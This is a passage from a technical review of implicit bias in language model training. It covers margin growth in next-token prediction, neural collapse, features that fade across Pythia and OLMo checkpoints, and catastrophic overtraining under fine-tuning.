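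| A homogeneous network | Normalization layers and softmax attention |
| Very large or very small starting weights | Starting weights chosen so that features change from the start |

Weight decay alone makes it hard to attribute a late change to implicit bias. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers for 100,000 steps with AdamW, a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴, then decayed along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to about 22% of its size over such a run, which is enough to remove much of an unused rule. Weight decay also keeps the weights from growing forever. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 result by Xie and Li that AdamW, on smooth losses, tends toward KKT points of the training loss under a limit on the size of the largest weight.

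### Which predictions can keep growing more confident

Suppose that token A follows a context 60% of the time, token B follows it 40% of the time, and token C never does. If we train the three logits directly from zero, the gradient on each one is the predicted probability minus the observed frequency. The gap between A and B therefore settles at ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. C's logit keeps falling because softmax never gives C a probability of exactly zero. Its distance below A grows like ln(0.9t), which is 6.8 at time 1,000 and 13.7 at time 10⁶.

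Real text has many such contexts. More than half of the sequences in TinyStories, a dataset of simple generated stories, begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows in about three quarters of these. Once the model predicts the comma with that probability, the comma's margin over all other tokens combined is ln 3 ≈ 1.1, and training no longer increases it.

As with label smoothing, this limit can prevent the two-feature diagonal network from switching solutions. The more copies of its training input have the opposite label, the smaller the initialization scale α must be for a switch:

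| Copies with the same label | Logit where training stops | Largest α that allows a switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.54 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 0.77 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit, given enough time |

In pretraining, the correct token's margin over every other token can grow indefinitely only where the continuation is certain, such as in a passage that the model can copy from earlier in the context or a licence notice that appears word for word in thousands of documents.

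Even there, gradients from the rest of the text limit the drift. When a model gives a certain token a probability of 0.999, the gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of only 0.001. In the 60/40 context, at the best possible prediction, the gradient on A's logit is −0.4 whenever A comes next and +0.6 whenever B does. These larger gradients average to zero, but they keep Adam's running average of squared gradients high for every weight that both contexts use. Adam therefore cannot magnify the small, consistent gradient as it did in the experiments on modular arithmetic, where all the gradients shrank together. This makes the fast margin growth that Gronich and Vardi proved for Adam on separable data unlikely in ordinary pretraining. Rounding also limits the drift, because software that computes the softmax in bf16 rounds the correct token's gradient to zero once the token's probability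 passes about 99.6%.

The 60/40 context also produces noise that never dies out, as random label errors do. At a learning rate of η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, the drift from label noise would take about 1/η² ≈ 11 million steps, while Pythia, a family of open language models, trained for 143,000. The comparison is rough because the formula applies to stochastic gradient descent and pretraining uses adaptive optimizers. The work on label noise described earlier did not test whether unpredictable text moves a large model between solutions in this way.

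If a model sees the same documents many times and has enough parameters to memorise them, it can learn which token followed each context, so the next token is no longer ambiguous. Fine-tuning, in which developers continue training a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, is often closer to this situation than pretraining is.

### The theory of next-token prediction

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, proved a general version of the three-token example. He kept the vector that represents each context fixed and trained only the last layer, which turns these vectors into logits. The loss cannot fall below the entropy of the training data, which measures how unpredictable the next tokens are. The model can approach this bound only if two conditions hold. First, some setting of the weights must reproduce the observed log-odds between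 all the tokens that follow each context. Second, some setting of the weights must give equal logits to all of those tokens and put every token that never follows the context at least 1 below them.

Under these conditions, gradient descent splits the weights into two parts. One converges to finite values that reproduce the observed frequencies. The other grows without limit in the direction that maximises the margin between tokens that do and do not follow each context. This growth is the same drift toward larger margins that occurs in ordinary classification, but here it affects only which tokens the model rules out.

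*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) allows the context vectors to change too. It predicts that the growing part of the logits eventually dominates, and that contexts followed by the same set of tokens end up with vectors pointing in the same direction, regardless of the tokens' frequencies.

For example, suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, and only A or B ever follows two contexts. A follows the first context 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Let M be the amount by which the average logit of A and B exceeds the logit of C. The cosine between the two contexts' logits, each centered to mean zero, is about 0.05 when M is 2, 0.75 when M is 5 and 0.98 when M is 20. Growth in this margin therefore makes the two representations more similar, but the model still predicts A after the first context and B after the second, because the logit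 of A minus the logit of B stays at 2.2 in the first and −2.2 in the second.

Zhao and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a four-layer transformer trained on about 3,050 contexts, of which about 400 were distinct, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens. They trained it until the loss was within about 10⁻⁴ of the entropy. The theory requires context vectors to have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, but real language models have far fewer. The theory also analyzes the solutions of a problem with a shrinking weight penalty in place of the path of gradient descent.

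Variable sequence lengths may create another difference between early and late solutions. Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi (2026), in *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training*, studied linear models that apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. The simplest such model has one weight w and multiplies the input x by w at each step, so its output after T steps is wᵀx. With w = 3 and x = 1, the output is 3 after one step and 81 after four. Under the exponential loss, the four-step example contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

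One theorem covers linear models with a yes-or-no label on the final output. If the loss goes to zero and the weights settle on a direction, only the examples whose margins grow most slowly determine that direction, as long as the model also classifies the others correctly. These slow-growing examples are often the shorter sequences, so longer sequences can influence the early solution and then lose their influence on the late one. The theorem does not cover next-token prediction or transformers.

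### Structure that appears and fades in small language models

Thrampoulidis considers it very unlikely that every context has a single continuation, since contexts repeat in a large dataset. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from the opposite observation that contexts of thousands of tokens are almost always unique. If each context has one label and the labels are equally common, the theory of neural collapse predicts that long training gives all contexts with the same label the same vector and puts the vectors for different labels equally far apart, so the vectors no longer reflect any other similarity between contexts.

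In one experiment, small transformers were trained on 800 sequences. Each sequence contained a unique ID, a colour and a shape, and had one of eight labels such as "red circle". Early in training, around epoch 30, the vectors for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue stars, although training on these labels did not reward this similarity. By epoch 10,000 this structure had weakened, and the vectors had moved toward equal distances between labels. Both the rise and the fall were clearer in larger networks. The same pattern appeared in two more complex artificial languages, although the narrowest networks kept more of the early structure in one of them.

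A simpler model isolates the cause better. It adds up a vector for each input token, rescales the sum to length 1 and applies a linear classifier. Trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy from small weights, with no penalty in the loss, it also learned the shared attributes first and lost them later. Zhao and colleagues proved that the first step of gradient descent favours shared attributes under certain initial conditions, and that every global minimum has the structure that depends only on labels. Without the rescaling, the model converges to the attribute structure, so the early structure would persist. The normalization layers in language models do something similar to this rescaling.

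The transformers were trained on the same sequences thousands of times, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens with fresh data. Memorising a context's label does little to reduce the loss if that context never recurs, but using attributes that contexts share can reduce the loss on new text. In single-pass pretraining, the loss itself may therefore preserve the early structure.

Measurements on more realistic text show much weaker neural collapse. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 language models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories for 1, 3 or 10 epochs. The vocabulary had 29,233 tokens, but the context vectors had at most 1,024 dimensions, so the tokens' average context vectors could not all be equally far apart. With larger models and longer training, the vectors for contexts that preceded the same token moved closer together, and the average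 vectors for different tokens spread out more evenly. The average vectors also became longer, which suggests that weights or activations grew but does not show whether the margins on predictable tokens keep growing.

In these models, partial collapse was associated with better predictions on new stories. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, the evenness of the spread explained about 49% of the variation in validation loss. This is the opposite of a good early solution fading, although the models may not have trained long enough to reach the later phase. All the models used weight decay, and a decay of 0.1 produced more collapse than 0.0005, so the experiments cannot show how much collapse would occur without weight decay.

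### What changes first in real pretraining runs

The lazy explanation of a solution switch requires a network to fit its data before its features change much. In language models, the features seem to change first. Billa measured the effective number of dimensions in the hidden states (the vectors inside the network) of small transformers learning eight algorithmic tasks. This number fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. On the harder tasks, accuracy improved only after this. The same fall and recovery occurred in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

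A brief low-dimensional stage followed by a richer one resembles saddle-to-saddle dynamics, as does the order in which the smallest transformer learned its tasks. It could copy five tokens by step 700, add two-digit numbers by step 5,700 and multiply one-digit by two-digit numbers by step 6,900. But networks can learn easy tasks before hard ones without pausing near saddles, and Billa did not test for saddles. The networks also changed less abruptly than the jumps in accuracy suggest, because the probability of the correct answer passed its halfway point 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%.

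Dating such changes from a model's answers can also mislead in another way. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the readout, the last matrix in a language model, which turns the final hidden state into logits. In Pythia, the readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B favoured "is" over "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The fully trained readout, applied to the same hidden state, favoured "are". The network had already encoded that the subject was plural, but its readout at step 1,000 could not yet turn this into the correct verb.

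They then trained three models of 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A higher rate closed this gap sooner and hardly changed the final loss. The same test could help show whether a lost ability has disappeared from the network or remains in the hidden states but no longer affects the output.

### Fading between public checkpoints

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, which let researchers look for abilities that fade. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints of two open models, Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and OLMo-1B after 4 billion, 33 billion and about 3 trillion. Early in training, the features that mattered most for matching subjects and verbs detected simple patterns such as suffixes and irregular plurals. Later, more abstract grammatical features mattered most, and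 the models relied less on the simple ones. OLMo seems to have kept more of its simple detectors than Pythia did.

This resembles a solution switch because it changes how a model solves a task. However, the models were still far from fitting their data, so the ordinary training loss is enough to explain why better features displaced worse ones. The share of features that fade also depends on which checkpoint the count starts from. He and colleagues found that almost none of the readout's features counted as decaying early once they left out the first checkpoints, and that OLMo-2-7B had few such features even with those checkpoints included.

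The clearest drop in a model's accuracy is weak evidence that one learned solution replaced another. Billa reports that Pythia-410M scored 28% at step 100,000 on what appears to be a test of logical deduction, then fell to 4%. The logical deduction test had only 26 questions, so these scores would correspond to about seven correct answers and then one. Since 28% was the highest score among many checkpoints, much of the fall could be chance. The test of in-context learning had only 16 items, too few to detect a gradual decline like the one in small transformers.

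Larger collections of checkpoints could provide a better test. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) covers OLMo-2 models with up to 13 billion parameters, OLMo-3 7B and three sizes of Pythia. It studies the order in which skills emerge, so it uses about 20 checkpoints per model from at most the first trillion tokens and would miss skills that fade later. Testing for implicit bias would also require matched runs with and without weight decay, because comparing checkpoints from one run shows when a model changed but not why.

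### Harm from longer pretraining

The best evidence that long training can harm a real language model comes from fine-tuning experiments. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and 2% lower on a test of science questions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though it was the better model before fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

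Pretraining therefore made the weights easier to disturb but did not replace a good solution with a worse one. In smaller models, both adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate damaged predictions more after longer pretraining. Springer and colleagues also proved that learning features one after another, as networks do when they start from small weights, makes a linear model increasingly sensitive to later changes.

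Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, connect this sensitivity to an implicit bias of the learning rate. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter language models on a dataset of conversations. At the same training loss, runs with higher learning rates had lost more of the model's general abilities, and their internal features had rotated further from the pretrained ones. Small learning rates thus kept fine-tuning closer to the lazy regime.

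Rofin and colleagues explain the difference by looking at single steps. The features rotate in proportion to the length of a step, but the reduction in loss grows more slowly than the step length. If a full step lowers the loss by 0.5 and a half step lowers it by 0.375, full steps rotate the features about 1.5 times as much for the same total improvement.

A diagonal linear network with 100 features behaved in the same way. It started with weights on features 23 to 66 and was then trained on a task that needed features 0 to 45. Every run used the square loss without a weight penalty and reached almost zero loss. With large steps, the network lost much more of the pretrained features that the new task did not need. The early solution faded without a penalty, but the cause was the size and noise of minibatch steps, which are absent in gradient flow.

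One proposed explanation for overtraining is the decay of the learning rate during pretraining. Gradient descent tends to move into sharper regions until it reaches the curvature limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a decaying learning rate raises this limit. At a given learning rate, fine-tuning is closer to instability when the pretrained solution is sharper, and it changes the features more. Rofin and colleagues caution that there is no definitive proof that language models follow this pattern, because these models are trained in a single pass over the data, with minibatches and adaptive optimizers.

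Springer and colleagues' smaller runs complicate this explanation. Public checkpoints from one run were saved at different learning rates, so the team pretrained separate models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. Models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. The final learning rate cannot explain this, but a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, which may give the sharpness more time to rise.

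It is uncertain how far the effect extends to larger models. OLMo-1B showed it after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. OLMo-7B did not show it after 3 trillion, which is only about 430 per parameter. If the threshold depended only on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B, which is similar in size, was trained on 15 trillion tokens.
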